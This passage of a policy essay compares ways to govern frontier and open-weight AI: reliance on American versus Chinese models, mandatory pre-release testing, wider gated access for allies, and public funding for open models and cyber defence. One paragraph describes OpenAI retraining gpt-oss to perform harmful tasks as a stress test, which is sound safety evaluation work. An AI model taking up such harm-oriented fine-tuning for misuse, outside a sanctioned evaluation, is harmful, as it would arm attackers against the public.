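Countries could also exchange dependence on American AI for dependence on Chinese AI. The Stimson Center, which favours openness, warns that the June order gave foreign governments a reason to turn to Chinese AI. An agency that chose GLM-5.3 to escape American control would rely on a Chinese company for the next version, and Beijing could stop that version's release.

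But in an emergency, depending on Mythos is worse than depending on GLM-5.3. Mythos customers lost a working model in June, while GLM-5.3 users could lose only its successor and would have months to look for another supplier. Losing future models is a more serious worry over several years, and money may be as much of a problem as politics. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. With so much less revenue, these firms may not keep giving away their best models.

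### Three policies compared

Governments could require tests before developers publish weights, get more institutions into the gated programmes, or spend public money on open models and defence. Public money has two rows in the table because its effects differ so much depending on how it is used.

| Policy | Effect on concentration | Effect on misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests or limits before release | Leaders keep their advantage for longer | Attackers wait longer, if developers in every major country take part |
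| Wider gated access for allies and public bodies | More institutions can use the best models, but the same firms and governments decide | Developers keep records, though thieves have more accounts to steal |
| Public funding of open models | More suppliers and a higher floor; most of the gap remains | Attackers get the same models |
| Public funding of repairs and defensive tools | Institutions depend less on having the best model | Attackers have fewer flaws to use, though they can copy published tools |

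### Tests before release

In his reply to the letter, Amodei rejects a ban on open weights. He agrees with the signatories that such models increase competition and give customers more control, but doubts that broad access favours defenders. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those of start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that China would have to take part for the tests to work.

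In June, Dario Amodei had proposed a stricter system based on the US aviation regulator. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* reports that independent auditors would examine models above a set amount of computing power, and that the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

In a 2025 report for the think tank CFG, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend that developers release more capable models only with stronger evidence that they can control the risks. In an opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

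They illustrate the need for a shared standard with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to do harmful tasks, compared it with existing models and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous. This is a sensible test, but the baseline changes with each new release. If each developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last one, the total increase in danger can become large without any developer breaking the rule. DeepSeek and Alibaba then released similar models without publishing comparable tests.

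Even a short delay could help defenders. In the toy model of flaw repair, assuming the faster rate and a four-month lag, an extra month of testing would reduce the share of flaws left unrepaired from 25% to 18%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing free competitors. The investor David Sacks accuses it of "regulatory capture", meaning frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The exemption for less capable models partly answers this charge. Amodei also opposes a ban on Chinese open weights, and concedes that one would protect American companies from competition.

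A better objection is that the same test can treat open and closed models very differently. If a closed model builds exploits too well, its developer can add filters and monitor users to pass the test, but the developer of an equally skilled open-weight model can't do either once people have copies. Regulators can't reverse the release either, so a cautious regulator would have to block it. Rules that look neutral could therefore end open release at the level of skill where agencies without access to Mythos most want it. Amodei thinks research on modular training may make open weights safer, but so far that is a hope. Limiting weights to verified users would preserve some independence, though a single leaked copy would defeat the limit.

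### Wider access for allies

Anthropic and OpenAI already follow the second policy, and the European Commission has asked them to expand it. Both companies profit from it because every new member is a customer who may come to depend on them. OpenAI plans to give public bodies $1 billion in subsidies, which would protect some that couldn't otherwise pay and also introduce them to its products.

Of the three policies, only this one gives outsiders the best models during the months when the gap matters most. An allied ministry with Mythos can look for the 20 flaws that an open-weight tool misses.

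The best objection to Glasswing is the June order, which shut out the foreign institutions newly invited to join. An allied government could ask for a treaty that guarantees notice before any suspension, or for a copy of the model on servers in its own territory. Either would require Washington to give up some control, and the second would also require Anthropic to trust another country to guard its weights. Until someone offers such terms, an ally needs a tested open-weight model as a fallback.

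### Public money

The letter's signatories want the US government to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They would benefit in different ways, since NVIDIA sells the chips, Microsoft rents them out, and many of the smaller companies want cheap models. Two days before the letter, according to AI Central, 179 start-ups had told the White House that they needed access to foreign open-weight models to stay in business.

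Public funding could give countries a supplier whose decisions don't depend on one company's profits. It would have to be far larger to close the gap with companies like OpenAI, which planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. That is more than 300 times the $152 million that the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed to the Allen Institute for AI. A public laboratory doesn't need to match OpenAI to improve the models available to everyone, since Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 greatly without training a new base model. But attackers could download a publicly funded model too, and taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for a model that is better at building exploits.

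The Stimson Center would rather spend money on resilience, meaning systems that survive attacks whichever model the attacker uses. It notes that the Trump administration instead proposed cutting $700 million from the cyber agency CISA for 2027. The proposed cut is more than four times the Allen Institute commitment. The same money could pay maintainers to work through the 4,458 reported flaws without a known repair. That work would help hospitals whether they used Claude, GLM-5.3 or no AI at all, and it would reduce the value of whatever the leading laboratories find first.

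The difficulty is that money can pay for a repair but can't make a hospital close appointments for a day to install it.
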